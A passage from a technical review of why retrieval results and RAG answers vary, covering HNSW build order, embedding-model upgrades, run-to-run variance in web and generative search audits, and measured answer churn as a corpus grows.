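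*Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) compared BM25 rankings from two growing collections. The study divided TripClick, a collection of medical publications, by date and added the parts in stages. TREC-COVID contains research from the early months of the pandemic. The study measured similarity to the first stage by RBO over the top 100 results. The displacement formula also predicts RBO, because it holds at every depth that RBO averages over.

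| Collection | Growth in documents | Old size ÷ new size | Measured RBO, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripClick | 565,737 → 1,085,094 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| TripClick | 565,737 → 1,510,743 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TREC-COVID | 51,045 → 59,851 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| TREC-COVID | 51,045 → 191,175 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The formula's predictions are within about 0.1 of the measured values in every case, so displacement probably accounts for most of the change. TripClick kept slightly more of its old results than predicted, and TREC-COVID kept slightly fewer. The most likely reason for the TREC-COVID shortfall is that the newer papers matched questions about the pandemic better than the older ones did. Changes in word weights may also have contributed, but these figures cannot separate the two effects.

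### Is approximate search random?

Many engineers believe that an approximate index gives different answers from one run to the next. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (Sato, 2026) states a strong version of this belief, that results depend on the order of construction, the number of threads and the hardware. The results of two experiments on this seem to conflict, and the way an HNSW index is built explains why.

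HNSW arranges its graph of linked embeddings in layers. The bottom layer contains every document, and each higher layer contains a random sample of the layer below. A search starts at the top, moves along links towards the query until it can get no closer, then drops down a layer. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, whose length engineers call ef. It stops when the closest unexplored candidate is farther from the query than the worst one on the list. A larger ef makes the search slower but less likely to miss a true neighbour.

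The software builds the graph by inserting documents one at a time. For each new document, it searches the current graph and links the document to the neighbours it finds. Each document's links therefore depend on which documents were inserted before it, so inserting the same documents in a different order can produce a different graph.

Wang and Tallent tested whether rebuilding an index changes its search results. They computed embeddings for 100,000 passages once, used them to build each type of index five times, and ran 1,000 queries on every build. For each type, all five builds returned the same results in the same order. Neither running the search on a graphics processor nor dividing the documents among four machines changed the results. They concluded that approximate search is not a main source of randomness.

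That conclusion is somewhat too broad. The builds used the same random seed, the starting number from which software generates its "random" choices, and the framework kept the number of threads fixed. The experiment shows that engineers can make an approximate index repeatable, but not that two indexes will agree if nobody controls these settings. The four-machine result also depended on every machine finishing before the system merged their results. A service that answers before its slowest machine has replied would not have that protection.

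In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo*, Martinico, Nardini and colleagues (2026) tested how insertion order affects accuracy, the share of the true top ten that the search finds. They used hnswlib, the reference HNSW software, which assigns layers at random but inserts documents in the order it receives them. Their larger collection had 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, with passages from the same document stored next to each other. Shuffling the passages before insertion raised accuracy by an average of 1.98 percentage points, or about one more correct passage for every five searches. The gain was 3.71 points with a short candidate list (ef of 25) and 0.83 points with a long one (ef of 520). On a million image descriptors stored in no particular order, shuffling added only 0.12 points.

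These findings are consistent with each other. If the documents, their order, the seed and the timing of the threads stay the same, the graph and the search results do too. Changing the order changes the graph, and the effect is larger when similar documents arrive together and the search explores little of the graph. Collection size may also matter, since the second collection was 88 times the size of the first.

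Even with a fixed seed, building an index with several threads can produce different graphs. Martinico and colleagues explain that standard software builds the graph this way and uses locks to stop threads from overwriting each other's links, so the graph depends partly on which thread gets a lock first. Their own library processes documents in batches and sorts the new links before writing them, so with a fixed seed it produces byte-for-byte identical indexes.

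A live system rarely meets these conditions. Its index receives pages in the order staff publish them, but an engineer who rebuilds it may load the same pages sorted by product or title. The rebuilt index can then miss different documents than the original did, even though the corpus is identical. Two separately built copies of an index could differ in the same way. If a service sends each query to whichever copy is free, the agent would see rankings change at random, although each copy gives repeatable results.

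A small change in average accuracy can also hide a larger change in the lists. Two indexes that each find 95% of the true top ten may miss different documents, so their lists may agree on only 90%. The misses also concentrate on certain queries, whose results can improve or worsen the most when the index is rebuilt. In *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (Zhang and Miller, 2025), an HNSW index of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages found 97% of the true neighbours on average, but less than 90% for about 1,000 of the 6,900 queries.

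### Changing the embedding model or its precision

Replacing the embedding model changes results much more than rebuilding the index. Wang and Tallent searched 5,000 passages with three models and compared the top 50 results for 100 queries. They used exact search so that only the models could cause a difference.

| Models compared | Overlap of top 50 | Kendall's tau on shared documents |
|---|---|---|
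| BGE and E5 | 54% | 0.38 |
| BGE and Qwen | 45% | 0.34 |
| E5 and Qwen | 43% | 0.32 |

The displacement formula implies that a corpus would have to double in size to change the results this much. That growth would not reorder the original documents that stayed in the results, but the two models ranked their shared results differently.

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the disagreement. First, the Qwen model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model rather than one of Qwen's dedicated embedding models, so the comparison between BGE and E5 is the fairest. Second, few of the 5,000 passages could have been relevant to any one query, so most of each top 50 must have been irrelevant, and there is little reason to expect the models to rank irrelevant passages alike. An agent that reads only the top five documents might see somewhat more agreement.

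Numerical precision matters far less. Engineers often store embeddings as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory and time. When Wang and Tallent embedded the same texts in several formats, the common 16-bit format, FP16, moved the embeddings by about 0.0006, and BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, moved them by about 0.006. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical embeddings.

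They measured the embeddings and not the resulting lists, but the margin condition for reworded queries can fill part of the gap. A change of format moves the documents as well as the query. If embeddings have length 1 and each moves by ε, the margin between documents a and b can shrink by at most about

ε · ‖a − b‖ + 2ε

The first term comes from the movement of the query and the second from the movement of the two documents. For the earlier pair of documents, which are 0.63 apart with a margin of 0.003, rounding to FP16 can reduce the margin by at most 0.0015, so their order can't change. Rounding to BF16 could reduce it by as much as 0.017. But if the movements are in random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical change is only about 0.0004, so rounding should swap only documents that are almost tied.

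### Upgrading a live index

Embeddings from a new model are not comparable with those from the old one, because each model learns its own coordinates. For example, the tenth number in one model's embedding has no connection with the tenth number in another's. The whole corpus therefore needs new embeddings before the new model can search it properly.

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes the usual options for changing an embedding model. Engineers can build a complete second index and switch to it in one step, or run both indexes for a time and merge their results. They can also re-embed documents gradually in the background, which may leave old and new embeddings in the same index.

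With a mixed index like this, search results could depend on how much of the re-embedding is finished. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated embeddings usually have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero, while a good match might score 0.7. If the old and new models' embeddings are unrelated, a query embedded by the new model would find the re-embedded pages and miss nearly all the others. Halfway through the upgrade, the page on delivery damage might be missing from the results because it had not been re-embedded yet. The loss may be smaller in practice. On three text datasets, Vejendla sent new-model queries to an index made entirely of old embeddings, and the search still found 59% to 72% of what the new model would have found. It found 21% when the embeddings in the index came from a much older and simpler model.

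Vejendla's remedy is an adapter, a small function that translates a query's new embedding into the old model's coordinates so the old index can stay in use. On the three text datasets, adapters recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's results. But an adapter is trained to reproduce the embedding the old model would have given the query, so a perfect one would return the same list as the old model. The high scores therefore suggest that the two models already agreed closely on those datasets, unlike the models that Wang and Tallent compared.

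A later, larger test was much less favourable to adapters. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five families of adapter and argued that they should be compared with the old model, since keeping it costs nothing. In one typical upgrade, recall in the top ten (the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first ten results) was 0.834 for the old model and 0.881 for the new one. An adapter therefore had to retain 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model. The adapter they ran in full retained 46.8%, and the best of the five families retained 64%. Adapters beat the old model for only one pair of models, both from the same model family, and by too little to count as an improvement.

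Zhao and colleagues had more success with a method in which the old index proposes candidates and the new model re-embeds and reranks them. In the same upgrade, this method came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after re-embedding 26% of the corpus. Results can still shift while re-embedding continues, because the system also searches the documents it has re-embedded so far, and that set keeps growing. With every method, engineers must re-embed the whole corpus before they can retire the old index. Switching in one step has the advantage for stability that the change happens at a known time.

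### Stable averages, changing results

Teams usually judge such changes by average retrieval quality, which can stay level while the underlying documents change. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software documentation. The study tested 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, against snapshots of ten code repositories taken in October 2024 and October 2025. Between the snapshots, LangChain's own repository shrank by 67%.

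The later snapshot still supported all but one of the 640 key facts the answers needed, according to the language model that judged the documents. The quality of most retrievers changed little, and their ranking by recall in the top 50 was almost the same (Kendall's tau of 0.978). But the share of relevant documents from LangChain's repository fell from 51% to 25%. For one question about an import error, LangChain supplied 92% of the relevant documents in 2024. A year later, the relevant documents were spread over six repositories, and the largest share came from a competing toolkit, LlamaIndex. Those documents may explain the idea correctly but give code that does not work in the user's project.

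LongEval, a series of shared evaluations, studies this kind of change over longer periods. *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, by Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, describes its web data as monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant, from June 2022 to August 2023. Each snapshot contains web pages and real queries, and the organisers use clicks to estimate which pages are relevant. Teams use the earlier months to prepare a system, which they cannot retrain before the organisers score it on later months. A second set of snapshots covers scientific papers.

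The main score, average nDCG for each snapshot, is not always stable. In *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026), Wu and Yang report that the BM25 baseline's score in the 2026 scientific task fell 48% between the March to May 2025 snapshot and the September to November snapshot. The score of their best system, which searched full papers and took publication dates into account, fell 37%. The relevance labels change along with the papers, so the retrievers are not the only cause of these losses.

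In the first web snapshots, by contrast, the average score barely changed even though the result lists did. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) reports an average nDCG for BM25 of 0.269 in June 2022 and 0.272 in July. In their other study, Keller and colleagues compared the lists themselves and found an RBO of only 0.59 between June and July.

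Growth in the corpus cannot explain such a low figure, because the number of pages rose by just 1%, from 1.57 to 1.59 million. About 41,000 pages were added, 18,000 deleted and at least 197,000 edited, but the new pages alone should have left about 97% of the old results in place. Edits probably account for part of the difference. The changes may also have been concentrated in pages that users were searching for, since the organisers choose many of the pages to match the queries. September's lists were about as similar to June's as July's were, with an RBO of 0.60, although 559,000 of June's pages were gone by then. The change in a corpus's size is therefore a poor guide to how much its search results have changed.

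Average quality can stay stable despite this much change, partly because one relevant page can replace another without affecting the score. Many other replacements don't affect it because the labels cover few pages, on average 14 per query in the LongEval data, and most of those are not relevant. As with an agent's accuracy, gains on some queries can also cancel losses on others. Using June's labels for both months, Keller and colleagues found a root-mean-square change of 0.141 in the nDCG of individual BM25 queries between June and July, a measure that gives large changes extra weight. Some of that change may reflect good new pages that had no label in June, but it is still nearly fifty times the change of 0.003 in the monthly average.

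## Web search tools that return different results for the same query

The homeware shop can keep a copy of its own policy pages, rebuild their index in a fixed order and check what changed, but it can't do any of this for the web. If a courier breaks a lamp, the shop's agent might search the web for the courier's deadline for damage claims. The agent sends its query to another company's search service, and the agent's developer can see very little of what determined the results.

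### What the developer cannot see or fix

Web search runs on a live index that its operator can change without notice. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for search agents, describes this problem with Tavily, a web search service that agents call through software. Tavily does not disclose its index, its ranking model or its rules on how recent results must be. To get the same results again, a developer can only save the responses and replay them.

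A language model may also rewrite the query before the search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT search typically turns a user's question into one or more targeted queries for its search partners. For example, a question about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the first results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". If the rewriting varies between runs, identical questions lead to different searches. The developer can't always check this, because the output of OpenAI's web search tool only usually includes the queries, according to its developer guide.

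After a search, the model chooses which pages to use, so the sources under an answer are not the ranked list that the search returned. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that the external services can still change even when the model's temperature is zero.

Results can also depend on the user and their location. ChatGPT may pass a user's general location to its search partners. For business and education customers, OpenAI may send queries to Bing without user, account or device identifiers, which should limit personalisation by Bing but does not stop its index from changing. Search companies also run experiments that serve different versions of a service to different requests, and they may route identical requests to different machines. Outsiders cannot turn off any of these sources of variation.

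### Repeating an agent's queries on Google

In *DR Tulu*, a paper on training a research agent, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) measured how much plain Google results vary when a query is repeated. For each of 100 queries from an agent's tool calls, they compared two searches made either almost at the same time or about a week apart. The set_same measure counts the results that appear in both top-k lists, in any order, and pos_match counts the positions at which both lists have the same result.

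| Results compared | set_same, almost at once | set_same, a week apart | pos_match, almost at once | pos_match, a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.34 | 3.48 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 6.01 | 5.64 | 2.93 |

The first result differed for 12% of the queries even when the searches were almost simultaneous. On average, 2.3 of the top ten results differed between these searches, and 4.0 differed between searches a week apart. More than half of the difference after a week would therefore have appeared without any wait, so changes to the web can't explain all of it.

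Some differences are harmless. In one example, both searches returned Wikipedia's page on the spy and novelist E. Howard Hunt first, followed by pages from the same four websites. Amazon, Fantastic Fiction and Goodreads appeared in a different order, and Amazon's page on Hunt had a different address in each search, so a comparison by address would count it as two pages. An agent that reads all five results learns much the same thing both times, but one that opens only the second result reads Amazon in one run and Goodreads in the other.

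Shao and colleagues' software gets Google's results through another company, Serper, so Google's ranking may not be the only cause of the variation.

### Ordinary results and AI summaries

Generative search, in which a language model writes an answer from web pages, varies more than an ordinary list of links. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products on 11,500 queries in December 2025: the ordinary results, the AI Overviews shown above them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model with access to Google Search.

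To test stability, they sent 100 of the queries twice at the same time, imitating a phone and a desktop computer in each of two American cities. They also made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", shortening "United States" to "U.S.", or removing a question mark. The table gives the average RBO (p = 0.9) between the two lists of sources. Gemini does not account for device or location.

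| What changed between the two searches | Ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| City | 0.84 | 0.68 | – |
| Device | 0.79 | 0.53 | – |
| Cosmetic edit to the query | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The edits lowered the overlap by 29% for AI Overviews but only 4% for Gemini. Gemini's sources already varied so much between identical queries that an edit made little further difference, and the two products ended up with almost the same overlap. Grossman and colleagues nevertheless interpret the larger fall as a weakness of AI Overviews. Both percentages are approximate because the repeats covered 100 queries and the edits covered 200. Agents that write their own queries routinely introduce such small differences in wording.

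Personalisation had little effect in the one check of it. One of the researchers repeated the 100 searches by hand while signed in to Google, and the results were slightly more consistent than the automated ones, with an RBO of 0.89 for ordinary results and 0.73 for AI Overviews. The check used a single account, so it can't show how much results differ between people. Switching from Google to Bing had a much larger effect than anything in the table, with an average RBO of 0.14 between their ordinary results for the same queries.

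### Change over minutes, days and months

When a search is repeated after a delay, the results can differ because the web and its search engines have changed, or because of randomness that would appear even if the search were repeated immediately. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) studied these two effects separately in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. They ran 4,706 queries through ordinary Google search and five generative systems: AI Overviews, Gemini, two versions of GPT-4o with web search, and Perplexity's Sonar. They compared the links with those from a round about two months earlier, which did not include Sonar. The average Jaccard similarity between rounds was 0.45 for ordinary search and 0.18 for AI Overviews. If the lists from both rounds are equally long, they share about 62% of their links for ordinary search and 31% for AI Overviews.

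For the short-term test, Kirsten and colleagues asked the generative systems 209 yes-or-no questions, then repeated them after five minutes and after 24 hours. They set the temperature to zero wherever the system allowed it, and a language model classed each answer as yes, no or mixed. Depending on the system, 9% to 27% of answers changed class after five minutes and 10% to 28% after 24 hours, so the longer wait made almost no difference. In one case, an AI Overview correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later another said that it does.

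Answers to typical questions probably change less often than this, because the researchers kept only questions for which a separate language model put the probability of "yes" between 0.4 and 0.6, which favours ambiguous ones. The test compared answers, not links, so it doesn't measure how much of the two-month change in links was random. Grossman and colleagues' simultaneous searches give a rough estimate, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for ordinary results and 0.66 for AI Overviews, far above the two-month figures of 0.45 and 0.18. The queries were different, but drift probably caused most of the change over two months.

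Drift is hard to detect over a single day. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) wrote 32 German prompts on subjects such as running shoes and Swiss phone contracts, and sent them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode on most days for about six weeks. Later they sent each prompt up to ten times and compared only runs within 24 hours of each other. The average Jaccard similarity of the cited sources in each of four subject areas ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, and from 0.32 to 0.43 within 24 hours.

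Schulte and colleagues overstate source turnover when they describe a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 as a turnover of roughly 65%. Two equally long lists with that similarity share 52% of their sources, so about half are replaced. The study's rank-biased overlap (RBO) scores are much lower than those in other audits, partly because its version of the measure gives two identical five-item lists a score of only 0.41.

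The audits also disagree on which engine is most consistent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that the websites cited in repeated runs typically had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.50 for Perplexity, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.30 for Gemini. In Schulte and colleagues' same-day test, Gemini scored highest at 0.51, followed by Perplexity at 0.28 and ChatGPT at 0.23. The prompts and dates differed, and the companies may have changed their systems between the tests, so a developer can't rely on a published comparison to choose a stable search tool.

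### Which part of the service varies?

These audits test whole services, so ranking alone may not explain the variation. A different source may appear because the model rewrote the query, the ranking changed, or the model chose different pages from the same ranking.

Same-day variation can come from the language model or from the search results, so neither can be assumed to be the cause. Schulte and colleagues attribute much of it to randomness in the model, but Shao and colleagues found that plain Google results also differ between almost simultaneous searches. Search was optional for one of the GPT-4o systems in Kirsten and colleagues' audit, and the system rarely used it for everyday questions. Still, 9% of its yes-or-no answers changed within five minutes, and most of those changes probably had nothing to do with retrieval.

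Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, looked for evidence of the cause in a much larger set of repeats. They chose 200 prompts that call for a list, such as a request for robot vacuum cleaners suited to a flat with pets. They sent each prompt 50 times to each of the ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity websites with the location set to Germany, then did the same with it set to the United States, and collected 60,000 responses in four days. Two answers to the same prompt put a different item first 32% of the time. Drift does not explain the disagreement, because the runs for each prompt usually took a few minutes and answers further apart in time were no less alike.

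Differences in the visible searches also explained little of the variation. When two ChatGPT answers reported the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average RBO of 0.82 (p = 0.7). When the query was the same but the websites differed, the average was 0.77. This suggests that much of the variation arises after the search, but the evidence is incomplete because the visible queries and sources are only part of the process. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation, routing, experiments by the provider, or the service they used to collect the answers.

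An audit of Reddit's own AI search points to retrieval as a source of instability. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, which finds and summarises Reddit posts. They turned posts from ten large and ten small communities into 10,000 queries and ran the full set three times, with about five hours between runs.

| | Large communities | Small communities |
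|---|---|---|
| Median subscribers | 3.5 million | 210,000 |
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Queries with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median Jaccard similarity of sources | 0.60 | 0.43 |

For the large communities, 90% of the pairs with identical sources also had nearly identical text. Among pairs with different sources, only one in 8,657 did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation begins with which documents the system retrieves. This pattern would be expected if the model writes nearly the same text whenever it receives the same posts, but reusing stored answers could also produce it. The researchers state that Reddit Answers generates a new response to each submission, but they had no access to its internals.

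Even if they are right, "retrieval" here includes every hidden step before the list of sources, such as any rewriting of the query. People also post and vote during the five hours between runs, which could change the ranking. Goyal and colleagues don't establish why questions from small communities gave less repeatable results. Perhaps fewer posts match such questions closely, leaving many weaker candidates with nearly equal scores.

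### When stable topics are enough

The content of answers often changes less than their sources do. In Kirsten and colleagues' audit, the share of relevant concepts that each system covered barely changed over two months, even for AI Overviews. Goyal and colleagues compared the embeddings of repeated answers to the same question and found a typical cosine similarity of 0.91 for large communities and 0.89 for small ones, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same large community. In most of Schulte and colleagues' comparisons, the brands in an answer changed less than its sources did.

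The documents that change between runs may also be the less important ones. Goyal and colleagues knew which post each query came from, so they had one post that was certainly relevant. Reddit Answers found that post for only 36% of queries from large communities and 43% from small ones, but whether it found the post hardly varied from run to run.

*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes a test in which one commercial research agent received the same prompt ten times. The organisations, AI models and other entities in the agent's reports overlapped more between runs than the web addresses it cited, but the overlap was still very small. The median Jaccard similarity was about 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for web addresses.

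The measures of content can also miss differences between answers. The number of concepts an answer covers can stay the same while the concepts change. Two answers can have very similar embeddings even if one gives a courier's deadline as 7 days and the other as 14. Kirsten and colleagues found that the same systems were consistent in the topics they covered but not in their yes-or-no answers.

Stable topics are enough when an agent needs background or a fact that many pages state in the same way. *When Search Agents Should Ask* uses questions that rest on such facts, and its benchmark allows two runs to reach the right answer by different paths. An agent needs more than stable topics if its task depends on one page, such as the courier's current terms, or if it acts on the first item in a list. Stable topics also don't help someone who has to check the agent's sources afterwards.

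A query's topic is a poor guide to how stable its results will be. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, differences between individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts with objective answers were more stable than subjective ones, by about 0.2 in RBO, but most of the differences between prompts remained unexplained. To find out whether the search for the courier's deadline is stable, a developer has to repeat that search.

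## From changed documents to changed answers

Two searches can return different documents and still lead to the same answer. This depends on which documents changed, what the unchanged ones contain, and what the model would have answered without any documents.

### How a new list changes an answer

The simplest cause is missing evidence, as when the page on delivery damage dropped out of the second lamp customer's results.

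A plausible but wrong page can also appear in the search results alongside the right one. Suppose the shop publishes a page for trade customers, who must report damage within 7 days instead of 30. If a search returns both pages, the model may apply the wrong deadline. Reversing the order of the two pages may change which deadline it applies, because models don't give equal weight to every position in their context.

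The answer also depends on what the model learned in training. Many shops refuse refunds on clearance stock, so a model may lean towards saying that a refund isn't allowed before it reads anything. If the shop makes an exception, a page that states it plainly may outweigh that tendency, while a page that mentions it in passing may not. Swapping one page for the other can then change the answer, even though both contain the exception.

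### Growing a corpus from one shard to seven

Ning and Li measured how often changing the corpus changes the answer. They had a model answer 400 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, using FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The FineWeb index had seven parts, called shards. The system searched one shard, then three, then all seven, so each larger corpus contained the smaller ones.

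The question, retriever, prompt and model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) stayed the same. For each question, the model received up to 1,200 characters from each of the top eight documents. Its instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge as well and to reply "UNKNOWN".

Ning and Li ran every search twice and got the same documents in the same order. They then had the model answer each question twice from the same documents at each corpus size. Any difference between those two answers came from the model alone, which gave them a baseline for judging the effect of the larger corpus.

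Let L₁ and L₂ be the two answers from one shard, and H₁ and H₂ the two answers from seven. Let k(x, y) be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For each question, agreement within a snapshot is

w = ½ · [ k(L₁, L₂) + k(H₁, H₂) ]

and agreement across snapshots is the average over the four possible pairs:

c = ¼ · [ k(L₁, H₁) + k(L₁, H₂) + k(L₂, H₁) + k(L₂, H₂) ]

Excess answer churn is the average of w − c over all questions. Because disagreement is 1 minus agreement, this equals the average disagreement across snapshots minus the average disagreement within a snapshot.

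Ning and Li calculated it in two ways. In the first, a language model judged whether two answers stated the same fact, without knowing which corpus either came from or what the correct answer was. In the second, two answers counted as agreeing only if their text matched, apart from minor formatting.

| | Judged by meaning | Judged by text |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between one shard and seven | 21.125% | 81.188% |
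| Disagreement within the same snapshot | 10.875% | 74.750% |
| Excess answer churn | 10.25 points | 6.44 points |

If each question were asked once before the expansion and once after, 21% of the answers would change in meaning. About half of that disagreement would have appeared without the expansion. Comparing the wording would be far more misleading, since three quarters of the answers are worded differently even when nothing has changed.

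Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 10.25 points, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.2 to 13.4 and Ning and Li had registered the test in advance.

### Stable flips and steady accuracy

Excess churn is the difference between two disagreement rates, so 10.25 points does not mean that exactly 10.25% of the answers changed. A question contributes the maximum of 1 only if the two answers from each corpus agree with each other and neither one-shard answer agrees with either seven-shard answer. Forty of the 400 questions met this condition, and these stable flips account for 10 of the 10.25 points, so the effect is concentrated in a minority of questions.

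| Question | Both answers from one shard | Both answers from seven shards |
|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader's Star Destroyer | Devastator | Executor |
| Who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*? | UNKNOWN | Polly Walker |
| The top three in the Grand National | The 2013 result | The 2019 result |
| When did Rachel have her baby? | 4 April 2002 | 16 May 2002 |

In the Star Destroyer example, the expansion changed the model's answer from the Devastator, which matched the reference answer, to the Executor, which is plausible but incorrect. For Jill Bigelow, the expansion led the model to give a correct answer where it had previously given none. The Grand National question does not specify a year, so the model gave the result of one race and then of another.

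Ning and Li compared 800 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from each corpus. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, from 16.6% to 15.1%. A correct answer became incorrect in 46 pairs and an incorrect answer became correct in 34, for a net loss of 12 correct answers. In another 155 pairs, one incorrect answer changed to another, which does not affect accuracy. Some of these changes are ordinary variation in the model's answers.

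The accuracy score was also unusually crude. An answer counted as correct only if its whole text matched a reference, so a full sentence containing the right name was wrong. For 35 of the 40 flips, all four answers counted as wrong, including both dates for Rachel's baby. A more forgiving score would probably have detected some of these flips.

### A weaker result on quiz questions

On 200 quiz questions from TriviaQA, excess churn by meaning was only 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.5). Five questions flipped, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. The effect was most likely smaller because the model could already answer more of the questions without any documents. It scored 68% that way on TriviaQA but only 18% on Natural Questions.

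Ning and Li also gave 100 of the Natural Questions items to a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Excess churn was 8.75 points, while accuracy rose by 3 points. To check the judge, they used an OpenAI model to compare the answers to 50 questions from the two main tests. Its judgments matched 96% of the original ones, but no human checked the judgments.

The authors avoid generalising. They tested one family of models and one search service, on general-knowledge questions in English. They always added the shards in the same order, so they can't separate the effect of a larger corpus from the effect of the particular documents in those shards. They also can't tell which document changed an answer. The system searched only once per question, so the result can't be used as an estimate for an agent that searches repeatedly.

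### Why most answers survived

The answers changed far less than the documents did. The top eight documents retrieved from one shard and the top eight from seven shards had an average of 1.19 documents in common. The two lists never had all eight in common, and for 28% of the questions they had none. Yet 78.9% of answer pairs agreed when one answer came from each corpus, compared with 89.1% when both came from the same corpus.

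Corpus growth alone would produce this much turnover. If the seven shards are equal in size and similar in content, the displacement formula predicts that one seventh of the old results will stay, or about 1.14 of the eight documents.

Ning and Li don't give the shard sizes, but the search service they used is public. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a FineWeb index of over 180 million documents in shards of up to 25 million. Seven shards could hold roughly that many only if they were all nearly full, and therefore about equal in size.

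That the shards have similar content is a separate assumption. *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025), an earlier study of corpus size, assigned documents to shards at random to make the shards comparable. Ning and Li don't explain how the service divided its documents, but the measured overlaps of 1.19 for Natural Questions and 1.09 for TriviaQA are close to 1.14, so the shards probably don't differ much.

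The intermediate steps show roughly how churn depends on turnover. The second column below comes from the displacement formula, and the other two give excess churn by meaning.

| Change in the corpus | Expected share of results replaced | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents → 1 shard | – | 10.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 → 7 shards | 57% | 6.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 1 → 3 shards | 67% | 7.9 points | 2.1 points |
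| 1 → 7 shards | 86% | 10.25 points | 2.1 points |

On Natural Questions, replacing most of the documents changed the answers about as much as introducing documents did. Churn rose roughly in proportion to the share of results replaced. If that proportion held for smaller updates, a corpus that grew by a tenth would produce about one point of churn. This is only a guess, because the three comparisons use the same questions and the TriviaQA figures don't follow the pattern.

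Further growth can also reverse a change in an answer. Twelve of the Natural Questions items changed answers both between one and three shards and between three and seven, and six of those returned to their original answer.

Most answers probably stayed the same because many web pages state the same fact, so a new document can replace an old one without removing the evidence. The model could also answer from its own knowledge. It scored slightly higher on Natural Questions without documents (17.6%) than with all seven shards (15.1%), so retrieval wasn't helping it much in this test.

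For 29 of the 40 flipped questions, the model also gave a stable answer without any documents. That answer matched only the one-shard answer in 11 cases, only the seven-shard answer in 10, and neither in 8, so the flips don't show the model simply falling back on what it already knew.

Replacing seven of the eight documents would probably change more answers for an agent that works from a shop's own policies than it did in this test. The shop's rule on damaged items, for example, may appear on only one page, and a model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

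### Separating the retriever from the model

When a question is reworded, the retriever and the model both receive the new wording, and either could change the answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (Hamman, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates their effects. It also introduces Con-RAG, a method of training models to answer paraphrases consistently.

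Before any such training, they tested an ordinary RAG system with five paraphrases of each question. The system retrieved five Wikipedia passages per query and passed them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not contribute to the differences.

They measured consistency at three points. Retriever consistency is the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of passages the retriever returns for different paraphrases. Generator consistency is how often the answers agree when the model receives the same passages for every paraphrase. End-to-end consistency is how often the answers agree when the model receives the passages retrieved for each paraphrase. A larger language model judged whether answers agreed.

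| Dataset | Type of question | Retriever | Generator | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Short answer | 0.33 | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| HotpotQA | Short answer | 0.46 | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Several steps | 0.52 | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| MuSiQue | Several steps | 0.37 | 69.7% | 48.2% |
| ELI5 | Long answer | 0.27 | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Natural Questions | Long answer | 0.39 | 68.2% | 53.2% |

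On TriviaQA, 22.2% of the answer pairs disagreed when each paraphrase retrieved its own passages, but only 11.5% disagreed when all the paraphrases used the same passages. Sharing passages removed about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA and between a quarter and two fifths on the other datasets. The rest came from the model's sensitivity to the wording of the question.

Hamman and colleagues then grouped the Natural Questions items by how similar the retrieved passages were.

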